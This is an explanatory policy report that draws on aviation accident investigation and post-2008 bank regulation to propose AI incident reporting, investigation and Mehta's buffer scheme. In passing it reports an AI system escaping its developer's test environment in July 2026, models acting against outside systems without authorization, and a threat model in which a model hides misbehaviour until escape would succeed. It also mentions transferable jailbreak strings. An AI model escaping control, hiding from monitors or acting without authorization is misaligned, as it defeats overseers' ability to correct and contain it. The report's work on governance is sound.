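From February 2009 until January 2025, no crash of an American airliner killed more than one passenger. If deadlier crashes had still been happening once every two years on average, the chance of a 16-year gap would have been about 1 in 3,000, so flying had become safer. No group of airlines stayed out of the programs for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from sharing data, though the story of the United report suggests that some of it did.

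### Thirteen close encounters a day

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter hit an American Airlines jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The NTSB soon found warning signs in existing records. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 cases, about two a month, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

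Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*, reports that the board attributed the accident to the FAA, which had let helicopters fly close to the airport with nothing to separate them from airplanes and had failed to review data and act on recommendations to move them. The reporting had worked, but no one at the FAA had to act once the number of close encounters reached a certain level.

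The final report contains 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026). Of the recommendations, 33 were for the FAA, and in September 2026 the board called 11 of the FAA's responses unacceptable. According to Shepardson, the board uses this label if an agency disagrees, offers an alternative that would not solve the problem, or takes too long.

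The main dispute was over ADS-B In, which shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. Aircraft in busy airspace already have to broadcast their position using ADS-B Out, but they don't have to carry ADS-B In. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The helicopter was not broadcasting, but ground stations can relay an aircraft's radar position to ADS-B In.

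The FAA's administrator said in July that the agency could act on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. Among other steps, the FAA had reviewed helicopter routes in several cities and issued a directive to keep planes and helicopters apart. A regulator can have good reasons to reject a recommendation, since it must consider costs that the board can ignore. But the board had been recommending ADS-B In for years, and the FAA had not said whether it intended to write a rule.

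That left Congress to decide, and it has been slow. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In, but the bill then fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House under a fast-track procedure. In April 2026 the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Aviation Safety Bill to Address Factors in DCA Crash* (2026), the bill addressed all 50 recommendations.

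By mid-November, negotiators had agreed on the rules for civilian aircraft but not on those for the military (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*). They announced a full agreement on December 7. *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) says the final text also narrows an exemption that had let military aircraft fly near busy airports without broadcasting their position. Leaders expected to attach the bill to a year-end package, perhaps a government funding bill due for a vote that week (ABC News, 2026, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*). If the bill passes, the deadline for ADS-B In will be 2031, six years after the collision (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*).

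### What AI developers have to report

Since 2020, volunteers have collected reports of AI failures in the AI Incident Database, an idea borrowed from aviation. The database accepts near misses as well as harm, but relies mostly on press stories and what outsiders notice. Several laws and bills would make developers report failures themselves. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares how the laws define an incident and finds that they differ most over events that hurt nobody.

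| | Who receives the report | Deadline | Does an event count if nobody is hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this shows a greater risk of catastrophe |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Same definition as California |
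| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Near misses do not, but damage to property, infrastructure or rights can |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (a bill) | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours, plus a report to police within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, for stolen model weights, loss of control and the same kind of deception |
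| AI Incident Reporting Act (a bill) | The Secretary of Commerce | 7 days | Yes, and near misses have their own clause |

Under SB 53, a developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control of the model, under those headings only if someone died or was injured. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) copies much of the Californian definition but drops this condition. This is a large improvement, because the best chance to learn from such an event comes before anyone is hurt.

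The European rules in the table cover uses such as medical devices and hiring, and will take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. A separate rule requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", but the Act's definition of a serious incident still requires harm.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) dates to June 25, comes closest to aviation's idea of a near miss. Developers would have to report a serious incident that was reasonably likely to happen and that only luck prevented. But this wording excludes an attack stopped by the developer's last working safeguard. Aviation investigators want to hear about such events, because when a collision alarm saves two planes,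 every earlier safeguard has failed.

Neither bill is law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, an original sponsor, has since proposed a revised version. The July version would have overridden the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), but Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

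Who receives the reports may affect what developers admit. Under the July text, the Under Secretary would receive them, write the rules for developers, and license the organizations that check them. This resembles the FAA's 1975 arrangement, which pilots distrusted. California's emergency office is more like NASA, since it doesn't regulate AI.

Moran's bill addresses distrust by limiting the use of reports. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in court, though people could still sue using evidence they found elsewhere. Congress set a similar limit on the use of accident reports in 1934. Unlike NASA's system, which gives no immunity for deliberate violations, Moran's bill makes no exception for them. The bill would also bar governments from using reports to regulate the developer, except to address a risk to public safety or national security. Regulators would have to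 rely on that exception often, since changing the rules is much of the purpose of reporting.

Protections for companies do not cover the engineers who notice a problem. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let members of the public, including a developer's own staff, report incidents in confidence, but it would not stop the developer from firing staff who do. SB 53 does protect some employees who report serious dangers.

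Outsiders would learn little from most of these reports. Under both SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the government would publish or send to lawmakers only a yearly summary, with the details combined and the names removed. The Aeronautics Branch published similar summaries of air crashes before the Rockne crash made its secrecy impossible to defend. Secrecy is easier to justify now, because a full account of how someone defeated a safeguard could help others do it again. As a compromise, officials could follow NASA's example and publish each case separately with the sensitive details removed, so that other developers can recognize their own problem in it.

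Developers also can't report incidents they don't notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents. Few governments are well prepared to receive reports. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

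### Who investigated in July 2026

In the week that sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, one of the most advanced American AI systems "broke out of its own developer's testing environment", as Representative Erin Houchin put it in a press release from Rep. Obernolte's office. It reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whistleblowers described other incidents that summer.

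Hugging Face published its account first, and the developer published its own five days later. Journalists then worked out more of the timeline. The public learned quite a lot within about a week, faster than the NTSB usually manages. But the main accounts came from the two companies involved, each with a reputation to protect, and no independent body had a duty to check those accounts or the power to demand the developer's records.

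Under SB 53, an escape that injured nobody would be reportable only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the loss of control alone would make it reportable. But the bill requires developers to report few details, and its reporting rules would not let officials subpoena more. Moran's bill allows subpoenas, but mainly to check that developers obey the reporting rules. It also exempts some behavior that a developer deliberately provokes in a test, and a developer might argue that an escape during testing was exempt.

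Researchers have proposed an AI version of the NTSB, and the United States has already tried something similar for cybersecurity. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and industry. In a 2024 report, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese hack of its email service, and criticized the company's security culture. But the board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and Congress had not written it into law. In January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of telephone companies. An AI board would need its own law, both to compel evidence from reluctant developers and to make it harder for an administration to dismiss its members.

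Investigators would also need something like a flight recorder. Sidhu and colleagues list records that developers should keep, including what users asked for, what an AI agent did and when its permissions changed. The list also covers decisions inside the company, such as who approved a change to the safeguards. User logs are hard to keep because they contain private information, and when many agents work together, their records may not show which one started the problem.

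AI investigators would have a major advantage over the NTSB because they could often repeat the incident. If a developer has kept the model and the logs, investigators could put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time to see what caused its behavior.

A new board could leave some of the problems it finds to existing regulators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that these regulators would need no new powers over AI to deal with some of the dangers that incident reports reveal. A bank regulator, for instance, can already act against a bank that uses a faulty model to approve loans.

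### If the first disaster is the last

Aviation could learn from its disasters because humanity and the industry survived even the worst of them. Some AI safety researchers, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue that the analogy with AI fails here. If an AI system much more capable than people permanently escaped control, nobody would be able to investigate the failure and build a better version. Developers would have to get it right the first time, which the aircraft industry hardly ever did.

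People often argue that developers can learn from near misses instead of disasters. Suppose an error must get past three independent safeguards to cause a disaster, and each safeguard fails one time in ten. For every disaster, on average, the second safeguard will stop 90 errors and the third will stop nine. A developer that studied these near misses would have plenty of warning.

Near misses often resemble the disasters that follow. In 1974 the United crew made the same mistake that the TWA crew later made. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but no serious harm resulted. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck at Three Mile Island, a plant of similar design. The operators there had never heard about the Davis-Besse event and made the same mistake, and about half the reactor core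 melted.

But the arithmetic depends on the safeguards failing independently. If one cause can disable all three, as the engine fragments did to the DC-10's hydraulic systems, disaster may come without any near misses. Yudkowsky worries about a worse case, in which a capable model that wanted to escape, and understood that a failed attempt would give it away, might not try until it expected to succeed. Developers might make this more likely by training models to stop every kind of misbehavior they detected, since this could also teach models to avoid detection. A fall in reported incidents would then look like progress even though the danger had grown.

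Models have not been this careful so far. The escape in July was easy to notice, and people can study failures they notice. This is a reason to set up reporting and investigation now, while there are still warnings to collect. But it does not answer the objection for the most dangerous failures, which people may have to prevent without ever having seen one.

People draw the wrong lesson from near misses. In experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, participants who heard about a near miss often treated the good outcome as a sign of safety and then chose riskier options. People may have made the same mistake near Washington, where airliners had landed safely after thousands of close encounters with helicopters.

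Regulators could guard against this by deciding in advance what a near miss will trigger. The FAA might have closed the helicopter route automatically, pending a review, once aircraft had come within 1,500 feet of each other five times in a year. Such encounters happened twice a month, so the route would have closed after about ten weeks. An AI regulator could require a developer to stop using any model that left its test environment without permission until outside investigators had found out why. This rule would sometimes stop a harmless model, and it would give developers a reason to look less carefully for escapes, so it would work only if staff could report them without losing their jobs.

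## Loss buffers and sector-wide supervision after 2008

Much of the danger in the 2008 banking crisis came from what the banks had in common, so nobody could have explained the crisis by studying a single bank, the way accident investigators usually study a single aircraft.

### How banks that looked sound failed together

A bank funds its loans and investments mostly with borrowed money, including its customers' deposits. The rest is capital, which comes from shareholders. Shareholders take losses first, so a bank stays solvent as long as its losses are smaller than its capital. At the end of 2007, the investment bank Lehman Brothers had about $31 of assets for every $1 of capital. If those assets had lost little more than 3 percent of their value, the loss would have eliminated that capital.

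Lehman and its rivals also had to renew much of their borrowing every day. Overnight loans were cheap, but lenders could refuse to renew them at the first bad rumor. Bear Stearns, another investment bank, had about $18 billion in cash and easily sold assets on a Monday in March 2008 and about $2 billion by that Thursday night, even though its capital was still well above the regulators' standard.

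*Understanding Bank Risk through Market Measures* (Sarin and Summers, 2016) reports that Lehman's main capital ratio was 11.6 percent shortly before it went bankrupt, while the six largest American banks had averaged 8.4 percent before the crisis. Lehman had only $1 of capital for every $31 of assets, but the ratio looked much healthier because it counted supposedly safe assets at a fraction of their value.

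Many of those assets were securities backed by thousands of mortgages from all over the country. International rules let a bank hold $100 of the top-rated ones with only $1.60 of capital. Each bank seemed well diversified, but many had bought similar securities, so they all lost money at once when house prices fell nationwide.

The banks then made each other's losses worse by selling assets. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and $3 billion of capital, and its assets lose 1 percent of their value. It now has $2 billion of capital, and to get back to $3 of capital for every $100 of assets, it must sell about $32 billion of assets, nearly a third of what it owns. If only one bank does this, the market can probably absorb the sales. But if twenty such banks sell the same securities in the same week, in what economists call a fire sale, prices fall, and a further loss of about 2 percent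 on their assets wipes out their remaining capital.

Losses also spread through direct links. When Lehman failed that September, a money market fund that held $785 million of its debt could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors pulled roughly $300 billion out of similar funds within days, and ordinary companies that borrowed from those funds struggled to get short-term loans.

Before the crisis, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank could survive a loss on its own. The bank in the example might well have passed, because it could sell assets as long as other banks weren't selling the same ones. Many of the rules written since 2008 are macroprudential, meaning they aim to keep the whole sector stable rather than each firm sound.

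### Capital and liquidity under Basel III

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards that its members write into their own countries' rules. It responded to the crisis with Basel III.

The main requirement compares a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank has $60 billion of business loans with a weight of 100 percent, $80 billion of mortgages with a weight of 50 percent, and $60 billion of its own government's bonds with a weight of zero. It has $200 billion of assets but only $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. It needs the following amounts of core capital, which consists mainly of ordinary shares and profits the bank has kept:

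| Requirement | Share of risk-weighted assets | Amount for this bank |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 4.5% | $4.5 billion |
| Capital conservation buffer | 2.5% | $2.5 billion |
| Surcharge, if the bank is systemically important worldwide | 1% to 3.5% | $1 billion to $3.5 billion |
| Countercyclical buffer, if regulators switch it on | Usually up to 2.5% | Up to $2.5 billion |

An ordinary bank of this size therefore needs $7 billion in capital in normal times, and one with a 1.5 percent surcharge needs $8.5 billion. Before the crisis, the comparable minimum was about $2 billion, under a looser definition of capital.

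A capital buffer is shareholders' money above the minimum, and a bank may use it up when it makes losses. A bank that falls below the $4.5 billion minimum is breaking the rules, and its supervisor may close it. A bank that has $6 billion is only partway through its buffer. It can carry on, but it must keep at least 60 percent of its profits instead of paying them out as dividends, share buybacks or bonuses. Lehman, by contrast, raised its dividend by 13 percent in January 2008. (American regulators now set this buffer for large banks using the results of stress tests.)

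The countercyclical buffer is the most clearly macroprudential of these requirements. Regulators raise it when lending is growing unusually fast compared with the economy, even if every bank looks healthy, and release it in a downturn. Britain cut its buffer from 1 percent to zero in March 2020 so that banks could keep lending.

Risk weights can be badly wrong, as they were for mortgage securities. Basel III therefore adds a leverage ratio, which ignores the weights and requires capital of at least 3 percent of total assets, using a slightly broader definition of capital. This minimum is $6 billion for the bank in the example.

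Capital would not have saved Bear Stearns from running out of cash. For that danger there is the liquidity coverage ratio:

*high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress ≥ 100 percent*

Under the standard, banks must assume that they will lose a set share of each kind of funding in those 30 days. A bank might have $50 billion of insured household deposits, $20 billion of company deposits, and $10 billion of loans from other financial firms due within the month. It must assume that 5 percent of the household deposits and 40 percent of the company deposits will leave, and that none of the loans will be renewed. These outflows total $20.5 billion. If the bank can count on $5.5 billion from its own borrowers, it needs $15 billion in cash, government bonds and similar assets. A companion rule, the net stable funding ratio, discourages banks from funding long-term loans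 with short-term borrowing.

### The two stability bodies

Before 2008, no American agency was responsible for the financial system as a whole. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on hundreds of billions of dollars of securities, and its federal supervisor was an agency that specialized in savings banks. Congress responded in 2010 by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the main financial regulators under the Treasury Secretary. The council's strongest power is to put a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability.

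The council has used this power on four companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. GE Capital sold most of its lending business and the council released it in 2016, which suggests that designation can change how a company behaves. MetLife won its release in court, partly because the council had not weighed the cost to the company. By the end of 2018, none of the four was still designated. The council could not designate OpenAI or Anthropic, because the law covers only companies whose business is at least 85 percent financial.

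The G20 group of large economies set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to do similar work across borders. Its members are authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and international institutions. Each year it names about 30 global banks that must meet the surcharge, and it checks whether members have carried out the reforms they agreed to. But its decisions are not legally binding, so it depends on national regulators to act on them.

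### Evidence on safety and lending

Banks have much more capital than they used to. Core capital at large international banks averaged 12.7 percent of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2022, according to Basel Committee figures cited in FedFin's *BIS Analysis Blasts Lax Capital Regs, But We See Study Flaws*.

The FSB (2021) concluded that the reforms for systemically important banks had made these banks more resilient and easier to wind down, and had benefited society overall. The draft version, *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020), compared the value of fewer and milder crises with the cost of more expensive bank loans and found a net benefit even on cautious assumptions. Total lending kept pace with the economy because other lenders took up business that the largest banks gave up.

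The draft also reports that the largest banks' assets seem to have become gradually more alike since the early 2000s, though the researchers could not attribute this to the reforms. More capital at each bank does not remove the shared exposure.

However, more capital does reduce the pressure to sell. Hellwig (2021), in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, criticizes the FSB for overlooking this benefit. If the bank in the fire-sale example had started with $10 billion of capital instead of $3 billion, it would have needed to sell only $9 billion of assets, not $32 billion, to restore its ratio after the same loss.

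The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) comes closer to showing that the rules caused the improvement. The banks most affected by the new rules raised their capital and liquidity ratios the most, largely by adding capital rather than lending less. Their borrowing costs also fell more than other banks'. Lending may have grown more slowly at banks that started with low ratios, but the evidence was not robust.

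Weak banks might have rebuilt some of their capital anyway, since investors had become wary of them. Both organizations were also judging rules they had helped to write. Most of their data come from before the pandemic, when the economy was fairly calm and interest rates were low, and so predate the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse in 2023.

Sarin and Summers found no evidence in market prices that big banks had become much safer after the 2008 crisis. If they had, their share prices should have become less volatile and insurance against their default should have become cheaper. For the six largest American banks, and even more so for large banks abroad, these measures were no better than before the crisis and perhaps somewhat worse.

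Their main explanation is that investors expected lower profits. Suppose a bank with $100 billion of assets raises its capital on paper from $5 billion to $8 billion, while the market value of its shares falls from $10 billion to $7 billion. Investors would then see less protection against losses, even though the capital that regulators measure has risen. The investors may be right, because a bank with good prospects can raise new money after a loss much more easily than one without them.

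Precrisis prices make a poor benchmark because traders badly underestimated the danger at the time. Sarin and Summers found some evidence of this, though volatility after the crisis was high even compared with earlier periods. Roosevelt Forward's *Larry Summers Makes the Case for Higher Capital Requirements* replies that one of their measures, how strongly bank shares react to the overall market, had been falling since 2013 at four big banks and was already below its 1990s level.

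Sarin and Summers suspect that market prices would have looked worse without the extra capital, and they want regulators to make banks raise more capital as soon as prices indicate a shortfall. It seems safe to conclude that banks can now absorb larger losses than in 2007, but their chance of failing may have fallen less than the capital ratios suggest.

### March 2020

The pandemic tested the reforms in March 2020, when investors around the world rushed to turn their holdings into cash. They sold even US government bonds, normally the easiest asset to sell, faster than dealers could buy them. Some sellers were hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to profit from tiny price differences and had to sell when prices moved against them. Some money market funds suffered runs much like those of 2008.

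The Federal Reserve bought about $1 trillion of government bonds within a few weeks. It revived a 2008 program to support money market funds and promised for the first time to buy corporate bonds.

Banks came through well, but the FSB acknowledged that unprecedented public support had helped them. The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of implemented Basel III standards* notes that temporary cuts in capital requirements seem to have kept banks lending, though this effect is hard to separate from that of public support.

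The worst trouble was outside the banks, where the new rules mostly did not apply. The leverage ratio may also have contributed, because it requires capital even for the safest bonds and so gives banks a reason to hold fewer of them. The Federal Reserve temporarily exempted the largest banks' government bonds from the rule in April 2020. Economists still disagree about how much the rule mattered. The Basel Committee's 2022 evaluation found few side effects but did not cover how the reforms affected trading, so it does not settle the question.

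Rules that covered only the largest AI developers could move risk in a similar way. A business could avoid the safeguards on a regulated company's model by downloading a published model and running it on its own computers.

### Many firms, few models

Firms that use AI can fail together for much the same reason as the banks did. Suppose 100 companies each depend on a model that has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. On average, one company a year will be hit. If they all use different models that fail independently, the chance that ten or more are hit in the same year is about 1 in 13 million. If they all use the same model, the chance that all 100 are hit is 1 in 100. A company assessing only its own risk would arrive at 1 percent in both cases.

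Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. The FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* describes a later failure at Google Cloud in London that disrupted payments and cash withdrawals at the financial app Revolut, as well as services at several other institutions.

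A second supplier helps only if its model has different weaknesses. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues wrote strings of characters that defeated the safeguards of small published models. The same strings often worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which another company made, but rarely on Claude 2. Models from different companies can therefore share flaws, and a bank would have to test for shared flaws before relying on one model as a backup for another.

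Regulation can also add to the concentration. Banks bought so many top-rated mortgage securities partly because the old rules required them to hold little capital against those securities. If regulators set looser requirements for banks that used certified AI models, and only three models were certified, more banks would depend on those three.

On August 31, 2026, the FSB published a letter about frontier models from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, described the models' effect on cyber risk as the most immediate concern (FSB, 2026). *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) notes that the letter followed tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute in which models had acted against outside systems without authorization.

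Like the IMF, Bailey was worried about finance's reliance on a few technology suppliers. The ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026) quotes his advice to prepare for simultaneous disruption at many firms and to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal" (blank machines). Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* reports that Bailey also cautioned in the letter that a faster pace of security fixes could cause trouble if firms can't test them safely.

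Bailey also asked governments to support the safe release of frontier models, because many governments have no procedures for it. The FSB, which oversees finance, could only request controls on companies outside its field. Financial regulators have much more power over the financial firms that use AI. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports that the European Central Bank gave eurozone banks until October 31 to submit plans for dealing with the threat from new models. That month, the FSB finished a set of sound practices for adopting AI responsibly, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026).

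European regulators can also oversee some of the suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models.

### Mehta's safety buffers

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a system modeled on Basel III for AI developers. It would apply to the models developers use internally, which are often more capable than their released models and which few laws cover.

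Its first layer is a reporting system. Developers' testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model was escaping control, security breaches, and flaws such as backdoors. A government office would rank the reports by severity and pass each to one of four expert groups, which would separately cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group would agree in advance on its first steps, such as cutting a model off from the network.

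The office would also compare reports from different companies. If the same trick for defeating safeguards worked at two or more developers within a set period, the office would flag a shared weakness that no developer could have seen alone. This is probably the most valuable part of the proposal, and the office could start on it without an agreed way to score risk. But Mehta admits that bank regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure how banks were connected. The two American agencies Mehta has in mind for the job can't compel developers to report, so the system would begin as a voluntary pilot.

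The second layer scores each model on three measures:

- **Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR)** estimates how widely a misbehaving model could do damage. It equals *C × A × R*, where *C* is the computing power used to train the model, *A* is its autonomy and *R* is its reach into other systems. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, with 1 for the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the industry.
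- **Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH)** counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. An hour counts for more if the expert is independent of the developer and has fuller access to the model.
- **The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS)** runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations.

Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical research assistant that took 3 × 10^26 computing operations to train. Its autonomy is about 0.70 and its reach about 0.15, which gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10^25, below the top tier. But the developer has disclosed only some of the tools the model can use, so the true figures could be as high as 0.85 and 0.25. The system uses the high figures, which puts the model in the top tier and gives developers a reason to disclose more.

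| | Model's score | Top-tier threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAR | 6.4 × 10^25 | Tier starts at 5 × 10^25 | Top tier |
| CRTH | 588 weighted hours | At least 1,000 | Too little testing |
| ARS | 0.62 | At least 0.75 | Not robust enough |

These scores trigger four safeguards. The model may send data outside its network only to approved destinations. It may not change the company's software pipeline until an independent audit is complete. The developer may not add users or tools. Outsiders must evaluate the model before anyone reconsiders its tier.

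The 588 hours come from 1,680 actual hours of testing. The developer's own team worked 1,200 of them, but these count for only 360 because the team isn't independent. To bring the total to 1,000, that team would have to work about 1,370 more hours, whereas a government institute with full access would need only 412. Developers would therefore have a good reason to give outside testers access.

Mehta also borrows from the rules for the banking sector as a whole. The most important developers would face stricter requirements, and all requirements would tighten when capabilities across the industry were rising unusually fast, just as the countercyclical buffer rises when lending booms. Bank regulators normally give a year's notice before raising the buffer. Mehta would use notice periods of weeks or a few quarters, since several generations of models would be released within a year.

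ECAR works against this purpose in one respect, because it measures *A* and *R* relative to the industry's leaders. Neither would change if every developer's models became twice as autonomous. ECAR could then miss a danger that was growing across the whole industry, much as traders before 2008 ranked the banks fairly well but missed the risk the banks shared. Mehta adds results from dangerous-capability tests and benchmarks, which would catch some of this danger, but a fixed scale for autonomy and reach would be safer.

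### Buffers without dollars

Bank regulators can measure losses on mortgages and shipping loans in dollars, and an auditor can check a bank's books because its assets must equal its debts plus its capital. AI risk has no accepted unit and, as Mehta concedes, no equivalent accounting identity to audit. Nobody knows how many deaths or dollars of damage an ECAR of 6.4 × 10^25 represents. Capital can also absorb any kind of loss, whereas testing a model for cyberattacks does nothing about an untested biological risk.

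Mehta replies that risk-weighted assets are also estimates, yet regulators still find them useful. Lehman's 11.6 percent shows how poor such estimates can be. But banks eventually report their actual losses, so regulators can find out which weights were wrong. Regulators can also limit cheating. Many banks used their own models to give themselves low risk weights, so the Basel Committee ruled that a bank's own calculation can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the standard figure. Mehta would similarly publish standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach. The tables would make developers' scores consistent, but without a record of losses nobody could tell whether the scores were accurate.

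Regulators could therefore reasonably use Mehta's measures to add checks long before they trusted them enough to waive any. A mistakenly high score that sends a model for an outside audit wastes time and money, but a mistakenly low score that lets a developer skip the audit could be far worse.

A second objection is that a bank's capital can cover its lenders' losses, but money cannot make up for irreversible harms such as deaths. Capital could still improve an AI developer's incentives a little by giving its owners more to lose. If the owners of the $50 billion firm in the earlier example had to put in another $10 billion, the firm would bear up to $60 million of its $1 billion of expected harm each year, instead of $50 million.

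This objection barely applies to Mehta's buffers, because they are tests and restrictions rather than money. They make a disaster less likely, as an aircraft's safety margins do, but they absorb no losses once one has begun. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve could create a trillion dollars to stop a panic, and Mehta points out that nobody has an equivalent tool for a misaligned system that is spreading.

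The closest equivalent to a loss buffer would have to be held by those who might be harmed. For a bank, this would mean offline backups, spare machines and staff who can work without the model, which is roughly what Bailey asked for. The bank could then recover from an attack on a shared supplier. For a biological attack, the buffer would be protective equipment, hospital capacity and the means to make vaccines quickly. These would limit the number of deaths but not reverse any, and governments would have to pay for them in advance.

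## Stress tests and plans for failure

A capital buffer protects a bank only if it is larger than the bank's losses, which nobody knows in advance. Regulators estimate those losses with a stress test, a calculation of whether a bank would survive a specified bad scenario. If a bank fails anyway, regulators can use its resolution plan, or living will, which describes how to wind it down without a bailout.

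### From a scenario to a capital requirement

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) tests large American banks in five steps:

1. The Fed writes a scenario covering a little over two years. In the one for 2026, unemployment peaks at 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices by 39 percent, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).
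2. Each bank sends the Fed detailed data on its loans, securities and income.
3. The Fed uses its own models to project the bank's losses and income for each of the next nine quarters.
4. It subtracts the losses from the bank's capital, adds the income, and finds the quarter in which the capital ratio is lowest.
5. The fall from the starting ratio to that low point, plus a year of planned dividends, becomes the bank's stress capital buffer. The buffer can't be less than 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets.

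Take the bank from the Basel III example, with its $60 billion of business loans, $80 billion of mortgages and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. Suppose it starts with $11 billion of core capital, and in the scenario it loses 6 percent of its business loans and 3 percent of its mortgages. That is $6 billion of losses, spread over nine quarters:

| | Losses | Income before losses | Capital at end of period |
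|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | $11.0 billion |
| First year | $3.5 billion | $1.0 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Second year | $2.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Last quarter | $0.3 billion | $0.4 billion | $7.6 billion |

The bank's capital falls to a low of $7.5 billion, a drop of 3.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. If the bank plans to pay $0.5 billion in dividends, its required buffer is 4 percent. With the 4.5 percent minimum, it must hold $8.5 billion, so it has $2.5 billion to spare. A bank with the same loans but only $8 billion of capital would be $0.5 billion short, and the rules would limit its payouts until it made up the difference.

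Under the Fed's stress test, a bank that makes riskier loans will usually have to hold a larger capital buffer, which makes risk costly to the bank before any loan goes bad. Because every bank faces the same scenario, the Fed can also see when many of them share an exposure. The test does not cover the further losses that banks would cause each other in a fire sale.

### The American test of 2009

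In early 2009 investors knew that large American banks faced heavy losses, but not which banks could survive them. That February, supervisors began testing the 19 largest together. These banks held two-thirds of the banking system's assets.

The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) describes how supervisors wrote two scenarios, one following the economic forecasts of the time and one considerably worse. They gave the banks a range of likely loss rates for each type of loan, asked for the banks' own estimates, and checked these against independent benchmarks. For credit cards in the worse scenario, they suggested a loss rate of 18 to 20 percent, but their final estimate was 22.5 percent.

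In the worse scenario, the banks would lose about $600 billion over two years. This would include 9.1 percent of the value of their loans, a higher loss rate than in the Great Depression. They could cover $363 billion of the total from income and reserves, and the rest would have to come out of capital.

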